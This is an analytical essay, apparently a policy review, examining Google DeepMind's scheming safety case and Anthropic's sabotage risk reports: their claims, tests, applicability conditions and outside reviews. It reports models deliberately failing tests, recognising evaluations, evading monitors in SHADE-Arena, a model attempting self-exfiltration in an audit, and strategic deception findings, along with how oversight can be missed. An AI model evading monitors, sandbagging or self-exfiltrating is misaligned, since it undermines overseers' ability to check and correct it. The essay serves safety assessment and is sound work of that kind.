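The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's in London and the non-profit SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four months of work between them. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. Mary Phuong explained what the top-level claim was supposed to mean before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. Other evaluators, such as METR in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, have had closer contact with the developer.

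The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method whose goal is a case so complete that no credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope and the logic, built its own model of the system, looked for routes to severe harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three counter-cases against the most important parts of the argument.

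Much of this was unnecessary for finding the main problems. Barrett and colleagues report that many of them were evident on first reading, and that with closer contact they might have just sent the case back and asked for the missing information. They also admit that formally weighing the evidence helped them think but did not produce directly useful outputs.

The reviewers applied a severe standard. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the bias of people assessing their own work, and they judged the paper as though a deployment decision depended on it. In fairness to DeepMind, such a decision may not have depended on the paper.

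### Was there a decision?

The public record doesn't make clear whether the paper's results informed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the model as already released by 9 April. The paper wasn't published until May, but the researchers could have shared their results inside the company before the release.

The paper also looks like research in some ways. It lists individual authors rather than the company, and its top-level claim is about "model X" in "deployment Y", like a template. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, came out in September 2025. It covers misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, but describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory.

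Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document about the model's abilities and safety, cites the paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' safety disclosures, lists the paper as the source of additional results for a 17-page Google model card. The card reported that an experimental version from March had not reached the level at which Google would investigate further.

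Barrett and colleagues read all three documents and still could not tell whether anyone at Google had relied on the safety case. If it was only research, many of their criticisms apply to a use that its authors never intended. But a reader of the model card could easily have taken the safety case for part of the justification for the release. A sentence in the paper stating its purpose would have prevented that.

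It also matters which model the evidence describes. By May, Google was offering a "Preview" version, and the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company might update the card as it improved or revised the model. Phuong and colleagues applied their conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months. This sets a time limit, but an informal one, with no measurable signs to show whether the case had expired early.

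Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem because developers are trying to improve the same abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold. An agent is more useful if it understands its surroundings, plans well, thinks creatively and grasps what other people are thinking, and the last three abilities also help with stealth. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what changes in the model or its behaviour would invalidate the case.

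### A broad claim about an undefined system

The top-level claim in the paper's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly makes a narrower claim about severe harm through scheming. The difference was deliberate. Barrett and colleagues understood the broader wording to rest on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On this reasoning, the model lacks the stealth to hide what it is doing, and somebody will stop it if it acts openly.

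This reasoning relies heavily on oversight, but the paper barely describes that oversight and does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it, or how long that takes. The reviewers recommended either adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm or adding "via scheming" to the claim. The second option would be a quick edit, and the narrower claim would still include everything DeepMind's tests had shown.

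The paper doesn't define "severe harm" either. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. That choice has some political merit, but it makes a safety case impossible to check. Barrett and colleagues therefore defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties. This threshold is probably much lower than DeepMind intended, and the difference explains some of the disagreement that follows.

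The paper also leaves open what the "model" includes. Barrett and colleagues sketched a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the software that runs the agent, its memory, its tools, the access rules, the monitors and the people who approve its work. By their account, the tests examined only the language model. That is slightly too harsh, since the model did act as an agent that could use files and commands. But the agent in the tests may differ from those Google's engineers use. A deployed agent might learn about its surroundings from its instructions, or from notes saved in its memory during earlier sessions, without having to work anything out. It might also combine many harmless-looking steps, none of which would trigger a monitor on its own.

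The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by some researchers at DeepMind or by anyone at Google, a company of about 185,000 people. If only those researchers use the model, the main danger is probably to AI research. If anyone at Google can use it, it might edit code for Chrome and Android, which have billions of users, or for Waymo's self-driving cars. The reviewers considered the exposure substantial either way, the possible harm severe, and the chance of stopping it uncertain. Carmakers or aircraft manufacturers would have to meet their strictest safety requirements for that combination. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's safety case needed similar rigour and, as published, fell short of it.

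### Harms that fall between the categories

A company that divides risks into categories usually tests each category separately. Misuse tests measure how much a model would help a malicious person, and the tests in the scheming case measure what a malicious model could do on its own, so neither set measures what a malicious person and a malicious model could do together.

In an invented example, a disgruntled engineer wants to damage his employer, and the company's coding agent happens to have a hidden aim that the damage would serve. The agent is bad at discovering how the monitoring works and at covering its tracks, but the engineer explains the monitoring to it and approves its changes himself. The agent could fail all sixteen tests and still do the damage, because the engineer made up for its lack of stealth and awareness. A test for misuse could also miss the danger if the engineer asked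 for something modest and the agent did more than he asked.

The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, because a model that makes one has nothing to hide, so a test of hiding is irrelevant. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a cloud service. The changes pass the automatic checks and a reviewer approves them. Later, an ordinary rise in traffic sets off a chain of failures that cuts off payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs only the ability to write code to cause this. The reviewers rated the scenario moderately plausible unless the company had additional layers of protection.

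Shah and colleagues had listed mistakes, and harms from many agents interacting, as separate risks, but Google's framework for severe risks covered neither. According to the framework, other company practices deal with other risks, so people at Google may still have been working on these two. But the scheming case cannot provide any assurance about them, even though its headline claim appears to cover everything.

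### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

Barrett and colleagues challenged the premise about oversight by looking for severe losses that had occurred under ordinary oversight and without special stealth. They give two main examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which they estimate cost at least $2 billion in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

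Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't meet their definition. The loss from the CrowdStrike outage does, although it would be an exaggeration to say that the outage significantly harmed humanity.

If losses of that size count as severe, the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the broad claim, which assumed that people would notice any harm the model did not hide. CrowdStrike's staff were not hiding anything, and nobody noticed the problem in time. The outage also contradicts the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

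The CrowdStrike outage does not refute the narrower claim about scheming, because it was an accident. Software companies release so many updates that a few contain disastrous errors, whereas a saboteur would have to find such an error on purpose and get it through review. The outage shows that such errors can get through, but not that a model with poor stealth could find one and get it past reviewers.

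However, the outage casts doubt on how much stealth sabotage requires. If a reviewer can miss a flaw that nobody concealed, a saboteur may need only to make a deliberate flaw look like an ordinary bug. It would also have many chances. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 95% of planted flaws. If they recognise the first one they catch as sabotage and withdraw the model, the model has only a 5% chance of success, because it must succeed at its first attempt. But if they take every flaw they catch for an honest mistake, and the model plants twenty, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Top human-level stealth might well be necessary for a long campaign to take control of a company, but it seems much less likely to be necessary for a single very expensive change.

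The reviewers mention a third case, arguably the best of the three, only in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had concealed with fictitious trades. Kerviel was an employee who acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was far above $1 billion. Phuong and colleagues could reply that he was one of the few people skilled enough to evade oversight, but "top human-level" would then have to include a fairly junior trader who knew how his bank's controls worked, which is a much lower bar than the phrase suggests.

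### How much the tests support

A model's failure on a test is good evidence of inability only if an able model would probably have passed. Barrett and colleagues applied this idea to each claim in the second step of the argument and expressed the results in words:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
| --- | --- |
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
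| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

Support is weaker for the claims a deployment decision would need. The reviewers gave no figures because any would be highly subjective, but invented ones help show why support is weaker. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that the model has a certain ability, and that a model without it fails the tests 95% of the time. If the claim is about the exact ability being tested, a model that has it might fail only 10% of the time. A failure would then lower the chance that the model has the ability from 10% to about 1%.

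The claim could instead be about stealth in a real deployment. A model with that ability could still fail the tests because they differ from its real work, because it lacks its usual tools and memory, or because it is failing on purpose. If such a model has a 60% chance of failing, the same test result lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 10% to only between 6% and 7%.

The number of tests makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow a single pattern, in which the agent must realise that it can finish its task only by changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count about three distinct tests. Most of the eleven last only one session, so they cannot detect awareness that builds over weeks of work. The tests also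 don't separate awareness from initiative. An agent that noticed the limit on its output but did nothing would get the same score as one that never noticed.

The reviewers valued Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion most among the stealth tests, because a model with strong general stealth should do well on them and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Strategic Rule Breaking is less informative, since a model could fail it through bad planning. The reviewers thought Decision Sabotage measured persuasion more than stealth, and they treated both it and Oversight Pattern as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

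Deliberate failure is the hardest of these problems to solve with more tests of the same kind. A model needs some awareness to recognise a test of awareness and fail it on purpose, so the ability the tests measure could also make their results unreliable. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to the reviewers, took no measures against it. An internally deployed model might even have worked on the code that runs the tests.

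The reviewers also note that established industries typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that nobody knows how to show this by testing a system from the outside. Google later reported that it gave models fifty attempts at these tests. A model that fails all fifty attempts at a task could still have a success rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level, and Google might run an agent many thousands of times. Succeeding once on a test is much less serious than causing a catastrophe, so the 6% isn't an estimate of the risk. But no frontier developer could meet the one-in-a-billion standard with behavioural tests, and the reviewers accept that the gaps they found are typical of the field. The more practical criticism is that DeepMind set no target of its own, so there is no way to judge whether moderate or weak support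 is enough.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the reuse of the argument

Whatever the purpose of the 2025 paper, the argument soon appeared in a document about a release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, repeats that a model needs basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm through the three kinds of sabotage. Google ran the tests again on a slightly earlier version of the new model, which solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. (The report refers to five stealth tests in one place and four in another.)

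Overall, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models. It did much worse on Oversight Pattern and notably better on two awareness tests, including the one about reading logs, which is among the few tests that do not follow the configuration-file pattern. Google concluded that the model had not reached its critical level for misalignment. It also said that it did not tie this level to explicit criteria for accepting risk because the research was at an early stage.

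The report does, however, rely on the argument in one passage. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

In that passage, the inability argument is the reason for not treating evidence of deception as a severe risk. This is a sensible use of the argument, which is meant to provide reassurance even when a model's aims are in doubt. But Phuong and colleagues' argument covered internal deployment, where Google controls the oversight, and Gemini 3 Pro was going to the public. A customer who lets the model run unattended overnight has much weaker oversight than the comparison with employees assumes. Barrett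 and colleagues noted that the 2025 paper suggested extending its analysis to real deployments but did not examine how internal and external deployments differ. The new test scores update the second step of the argument but do not extend the first step to customers.

Google also had evidence from tests of whether models can automate AI research, which it considers a more mature way of managing the risk from misalignment. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold on these tests. Outside testers, who designed their own tests, found the model better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, but inconsistent on complex tasks with many steps. They judged it unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own through such sabotage during internal deployment. Their findings support the original conclusion for one of the three kinds of sabotage.

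Google apparently reached the same conclusion about the next model. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on misalignment and AI research, including some impressive results, but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the critical levels. It published no detailed scores. Inconsistency is less reassuring than a complete lack of ability, because a model that succeeds occasionally may succeed often if enough copies are running.

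### From exploratory test to decision rule

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changed the status of the argument on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. The reviewers had worked from version 3.0. Version 3.1 makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level", a category for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches the level if these two capabilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

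If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google will deem its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model should lack the abilities that the dangerous scenarios require. This makes the inability argument a rule for decisions. The ambiguity that troubled the reviewers is largely gone, so their doubts about the tests matter more, at least if Google keeps using the same tests.

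The framework sets a lower bar for stealth than the paper did. Its test is whether a model can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", with no mention of the most skilled humans. The critical level used for Gemini 3 Pro had the same wording. This partly meets the reviewers' recommendation to lower the threshold. A model could reach the level long before it had the stealth that Phuong and colleagues thought necessary for severe harm.

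A model that does reach it requires periodic assessments of the remaining risk, but no safety case. Google requires safety cases only at critical levels, and for misalignment those levels now depend on a model's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The change is reasonable if models can cause the worst outcomes only through AI research. It is harder to justify for a model that is mediocre at research but has permission to change the code of a widely used product, which the CrowdStrike outage suggests could be another route to severe harm.

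Version 3.1 also defines internal deployment as release to Google employees for internal use, so the term is not limited to DeepMind. A separate category, high-risk internal deployment, includes building security infrastructure and automating AI research. For a model at the tracked level, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before such a deployment begins. The framework describes background checks and access restrictions as sufficient for now against malicious employees, but it does not discuss an employee and a misaligned model working together.

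Google can also accept the risk from a model at the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. The 2025 argument set this question aside by assuming the model had them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* later took it up with experiments that give Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 models an opportunity to sabotage a codebase during a programming task. In one, the model reviews an upgrade to a system that detects scheming, and a misaligned model would have a reason to look for an excuse to reverse the upgrade. Some versions give the model a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models.

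By October 2026, stealth and situational awareness were one part of a much larger assessment. The loss-of-control chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) checks the model against the tracked level, assesses the overall risk of losing control, and examines the model's alignment, including cheating and overreach. The overall assessment has separate parts on its scope and key assumptions. Barrett and colleagues had asked for both, which they could not find in the argument about "model X" in "deployment Y".

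## Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and the models it did not cover

Google DeepMind gave no measurable signs that its scheming argument had expired. Anthropic addressed this problem in much more detail in an October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May. The report set out thirteen conditions under which its assessment would also apply to later models. Of the three later models already in use, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

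### The argument about Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) assessed sabotage risk, which it defines as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, because it did not think it understood the routes to harm well enough for its staff to agree on one.

The conclusion does not cover threats in which a person's intent to do harm is central. That excludes terrorists who ask the model for help, and probably also a disgruntled engineer who works with a misaligned agent. Anthropic also set aside milder forms of misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

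The argument starts from three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
3. Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The evidence for the first claim includes Opus 4's mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and its attempts to collect payments through account numbers it had made up. For the second claim, Anthropic used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while another model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task, but it succeeded 26% of the time when it had a private scratchpad.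 The third claim rests mainly on an alignment audit, a set of tests for bad behaviour in simulated situations. In one part of the audit, Opus 4 tried to copy itself off the company's servers only in unusual cases, after many turns of conversation had led it to believe that this was the ethical choice.

Anthropic then applied this evidence to nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, hiding flaws in code and steering a government's decisions. The three claims are good evidence against long, covert plans but weaker evidence against a single harmful act. Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks of its own secrets, since a handful could do serious damage. It also considered this pathway the furthest from direct catastrophe.

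Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic's team had hoped to make separate inability, trustworthiness and control arguments, each sufficient on its own. The inability argument fell short because models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody was monitoring them. The trustworthiness argument fell short because the team could not rule out rare lapses in which a model drops its usual character, and no frontier developer had the infrastructure for a convincing control argument. Anthropic therefore had to combine the three, and it warned that weakening any of them could raise the risk substantially. The conditions for later models are very important because a new model can undermine the evidence on ability and goals, and a new way of using it can undermine the evidence on monitoring.

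### A rehearsal that no release depended on

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as practice for obligations that might come later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, required an "affirmative case" about misalignment only for models above a certain level of ability in AI research. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below that level, so the report was "not currently load-bearing" under the policy. The report uses the term "risk report" because it describes the level of risk, whereas "safety case" might imply that the risk met a standard set in advance.

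The report came too late to inform the release of Opus 4. Anthropic stopped adding evidence on 20 August and finished the text on 26 October, five months after the model came out. Bowman estimated that the whole job took about six months. Anthropic spent most of the last few months asking people who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman expected later reports to take less time.

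This makes the pilot an odd test of whether an argument supports a decision, because there was no decision. But Anthropic applied the conditions for later models, which were also practice, to real models.

### Conditions for later models

Anthropic explained that its conclusion does not extend automatically to similar models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Each row of the report's "Scope of Applicability" table therefore pairs a load-bearing claim with events that would cast doubt on it, unless further investigation removed the doubt. The rows resemble the application conditions in railway safety cases, except that they don't assign anyone to check them. These six show the range:

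| Event that casts doubt on the report | What an outsider could see |
| --- | --- |
| A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use, inside or outside the company | Public releases, but not internal ones |
| A new model's reasoning improves on Opus 4 by at least three months of early-2025 progress | A rough answer for released models, from benchmarks |
| Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful sight of the model's behaviour in a setting where a pathway clearly applies | Nothing |
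| A new model has five times the reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains worth five times the computing power | Very little |
| A major government that uses Claude relies heavily on any language model for high-stakes decisions | Whatever the press or the government discloses |
| Another major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Whatever either company discloses |

The trigger in the first row applies to nearly every new model, because even a little fine-tuning can change alignment. Anthropic exempted small patches to a model it had already evaluated, provided they used less than 5% of that model's fine-tuning compute and were not expected to change its alignment. For anything larger, it suggested repeating part of the audit. If the new results were no more worrying than those of Opus 4, the report would normally still cover the model. This trigger therefore mostly adds auditing work,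 and the other triggers determine how far a new model may differ from the old one.

Three months of progress is a vague limit because Anthropic named no benchmark for measuring it. Three months is an improvement of about 41% on a measure that doubles every six months, but about 19% on one that doubles every year. Anthropic expected that a much larger improvement would require a full revision of the report, so the choice of measure could determine how much work a release needs.

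The fivefold limit is more precise, but it is relative to the last covered model that Anthropic put into significant use. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, could quadruple with each of two successive models, a sixteenfold increase overall, without exceeding this limit. The three-month limit prevents some of this drift because it is always relative to Opus 4.

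Another row covers tests of the ability to commit sabotage and applies if a new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4. With a private scratchpad, Opus 4 failed 74% of the time on SHADE-Arena, so this row would cast doubt on the report only if a model failed less than 37% of the time and succeeded more than 63%. A model that evaded the monitor 52% of the time, twice as often as Opus 4, would not reach the limit. That seems a generous allowance for an argument that relies on models being bad at evading monitors.

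The threshold of 25 staff measures how many people could notice a problem, whether or not they are looking. During the reporting period, most employees who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved code changes automatically. For most staff, an automated supervisor checked 10% of the agent's edits and commands. A monitor of this type caught half of the simulated attacks in an early trial. A model could easily meet the threshold while nobody read most of what it did.

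### What outsiders could check

An outsider can see when Anthropic releases a model and compare the model's reasoning with Opus 4's. A researcher could also cast doubt on the report directly, for example by showing that a deliberately misaligned model can evade the full set of audit methods and still carry out one of the pathways. But most of the conditions depend on facts about Anthropic's training, staff and security that only the company knows.

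METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic gave METR its estimates of how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown between models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR could not directly verify these estimates, but accepts that Anthropic had good commercial reasons to keep them out of the public version. The public therefore has to trust Anthropic on the fivefold limit, as METR did, though METR had more detail to judge by.

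The rows about governments and other developers have a different weakness. They concern events at other organisations, where Anthropic admits it is much less able to monitor its models than it is internally. A government could rely heavily on Claude for months before anyone reported it.

### Why one model passed and two did not

Anthropic went through the table row by row for Opus 4.1. Before release, it ran a light version of the audit, including SHADE-Arena and its automated tests for misbehaviour, and found no major new concerns. Opus 4.1 was moderately more capable as an agent than Opus 4 but reasoned in much the same way. For six of the thirteen rows, including those on governments, other AI developers and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), Anthropic says only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing.

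Those answers are reasonable at launch, since releasing a slightly better model does not make a government rely on it. But such conditions can fail later without a new release. Anthropic acknowledged that the passage of time would complicate future analyses, and that this had not affected Opus 4.1 because the model came out before Anthropic finished the report.

Anthropic gave no row-by-row account of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It excluded both models because they had become better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness), and Sonnet 4.5 also because of its additional capabilities. If a model behaves well because it knows it is in a test, Anthropic can learn little from the audit about how it behaves in real use, and the third claim loses most of its support.

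The table's example events do not include evaluation awareness. The closest row covers new capabilities that call the audit into question, but its examples are better reasoning and reasoning that humans can't read. Evaluation awareness was Anthropic's only stated reason for excluding Haiku 4.5, so someone who checked that model against the example events alone might have concluded that the report covered it. Anthropic was right to go back to the claims its argument depends on. This was safer here than applying a checklist mechanically, but an outsider can't easily predict or check such a judgement.

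Both models had already been released. The policy did not require an affirmative case on misalignment for either, since Bowman and colleagues wrote on 28 October that Anthropic had not yet reached the relevant threshold. Their release was therefore supported by the judgement that they fell below that threshold and by the tests in their system cards, the documents in which Anthropic reports its evaluations of each model. The same cards recorded the evaluation awareness that kept the two models out of the sabotage report.

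Anthropic had also tried new methods on the two models. One was a small test of whether a model quietly does worse at work that could limit its own behaviour, but it was not sensitive enough to detect subtle cases. Another was a filter to remove unrealistic scenarios from evaluations, but the filter still needed improvement. All this is evidence, but Anthropic had not assembled it into an argument about sabotage like the one for Opus 4.

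The two models were not necessarily more dangerous. Anthropic thought the report would need "at least minor revisions" to cover them, and it considered their alignment training an improvement on Opus 4's. But customers who chose Sonnet 4.5 over Opus 4 got a more capable model whose published safety argument was less complete.

### METR's doubts about the second claim

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. It also agreed, partly based on redacted information, that Opus 4.1 met the conditions, and it believed the risk would be low for any other model that met them.

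METR mostly agreed with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Its reservation was that Anthropic had not made clear which tasks count as complex. It suggested defining complex tasks by their length, so that the claim would predict how long a task has to be before the model can no longer hide its reasoning.

The vagueness matters because Anthropic used this claim to defend the audit. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 had been faking good behaviour, it would have had to plan the deception in its written reasoning, and someone would have noticed. METR replied that recognising a test, or acting on a bad goal, may be simple enough to need no written reasoning. Training could make it something like an instinct. The second claim would then be true of complex sabotage but offer no protection against a model that behaves well only in tests. METR thought this unlikely for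 Opus 4, given its limited abilities and the experience with earlier models, but both reasons become weaker as models improve.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind the argument, including that training had not pushed the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Without an outside reviewer, the argument might have kept relying on an assumption that the company's own records gave reason to doubt. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

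### A missing condition in the Opus 4.6 report

When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage reports for all future frontier models that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It did so because it had become hard to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold in its policy, and a report written to the higher standard would make that judgement unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first left out the word "frontier", which Anthropic restored on 10 February. The word narrows the commitment, because a cheap model could outperform Opus 4.5 without being at the frontier. The commitment also does not cover Opus 4.5 itself.

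Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, shortly after the model's launch. It again found a very low but not negligible risk and again excluded threats in which human intentions are central, so the "very low" rating does not apply to people who misuse the model. That limit is easy to miss because the report also includes a finding that the model knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with that finding, though it added that the risk assessment was about models acting largely on their own.

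The new table also has thirteen rows. Anthropic kept the 5% exception for patches, the three months of progress, the 25 staff and the fivefold limit, but now measured new models against Opus 4.6. It changed several other conditions:

| Subject | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small-scale use before an assessment is complete | Allowed with hands-on human oversight of real-world actions | Allowed with meaningful oversight or monitoring |
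| Audit results that cast doubt | New concerning findings | Major new concerning findings |
| Backdoors, or hidden ways into software | A similar model can insert an effective one | A similar model can insert one that persists undetected in production code, or Anthropic finds new security weaknesses |
| Heavy reliance by a government | Credible reports of it | Anthropic gains credible evidence of it |
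| Score on SHADE-Arena | No fixed limit | Above 60% is clearly a reason for concern |
| Use of Claude at scale by another major AI developer | Casts doubt on the report | No condition |

Some of these changes make sense. A fixed score is easier to apply than a comparison of failure rates, and newly found security weaknesses are relevant. Replacing hands-on human oversight with monitoring is a clear relaxation, although it may reflect better monitoring.

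The last row is the hardest to defend. In the pilot, Anthropic did not expect other well-resourced AI developers to use Claude regularly for sensitive work, and it counted this as a moderate protection against sabotage at those companies. In the Opus 4.6 report, it expected substantial use by major technology companies, "including, in some cases, other frontier AI developers". It downgraded the protection from moderate to weak and kept the pathway in its analysis, but it dropped the condition, which might have put the report in doubt from the day it came out if Anthropic had kept it.

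Anthropic could argue that a condition is pointless once a company expects it to fail, and that analysing the risk directly is more honest. It did so to some extent, relying on the model's lack of dangerous goals and on the chance that other developers would notice clumsy sabotage. But it also admitted that it could monitor its models much less well at other companies than at its own. Without the limit on outside use, the argument depends more on the alignment audit.

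### METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

METR (2026) reviewed the report as it stood on 11 February and again after Anthropic revised it on 3 March. It agreed both times that the risk was very low but not negligible.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR disagreed with the conditions for later models only over the missing row. It rated this a significant issue because the case against sabotage at other AI developers would be substantially weaker if those developers used Claude at scale. Anthropic had already received the same objection from METR about the February version but did not restore the row when it revised the report. METR now only "mostly" agreed that the risk would be low for other models that met the conditions, whereas in October it had agreed outright.

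METR had also become less sure of the underlying argument. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the audit, since the model might recognise that the scenarios were artificial. It also thought the evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was weak. For this evidence, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

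The new limit on SHADE-Arena also has a problem. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on that test had methodological faults and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's performance. Overstating performance is relatively harmless, because a model would reach the limit too early. But the faults made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR reasonably considered this evidence, but it was not available on launch day. METR's agreement in March therefore supports keeping the model on the market more strongly than it supports the original decision to release it.

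### Mythos Preview and the end of the table

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of outside customers. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model. The model was more capable than earlier models, particularly at getting around restrictions, and Anthropic's staff let it work more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during development. It thought these errors were tolerable at this level of ability but would not be for much stronger models.

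The update has no table of conditions and omits all the earlier numbers, which were the 5%, the three months, the 25 staff and the factor of five. Anthropic repeats that its findings do not extend easily to later models, and says it will probably redo the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its overall assessment.

There is a decent case for this change. Mythos Preview differed from Opus 4.6 by more than earlier models had differed from their predecessors, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with those earlier models. If every important model gets its own report, Anthropic does not need to extend an old report to cover a new model. Haiku 4.5 had also shown that the listed events could miss the feature that mattered. But the table publicly committed Anthropic to specific reasons for doubting its own report. Under the new wording, Anthropic decides whether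 a training run could plausibly change the assessment, and outsiders have no stated limit to check that decision against. The loss matters most for models developed between two reports, such as a fine-tuned version that employees use internally.

Anthropic also left out the pathways that depend on outside use, including sabotage inside governments and other AI developers, because the model was not on general release. Limited access reduces the number of places where something could go wrong, but those two pathways concern a few powerful organisations, and a government agency or an AI developer can be one of the few customers. Whether the omission is reasonable depends on who the customers were and what they let the model do, and the update's account of deployment does not describe either.

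Anthropic also changed its definition of the threat. The Opus 4.6 report included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of sabotage, but the Mythos Preview update excludes "honest mistakes". The two risk ratings therefore cover slightly different harms, and the difference between them may understate how much the risk grew.

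## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and the threats they left out

Each of Anthropic's sabotage reports assessed one model. In 2026, the company also began publishing risk reports about its work as a whole, which cover several kinds of catastrophe and include models it uses only internally. These reports come closer to what a deployment decision needs because they cover more of the risk the company takes on, but they still leave a lot out. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic also claims that its list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe is sufficient, a claim it had avoided in the 2025 pilot.

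### What the two reports cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February divides catastrophic risk into four threat models:

| Threat model | Models analysed in most detail | Anthropic's rating |
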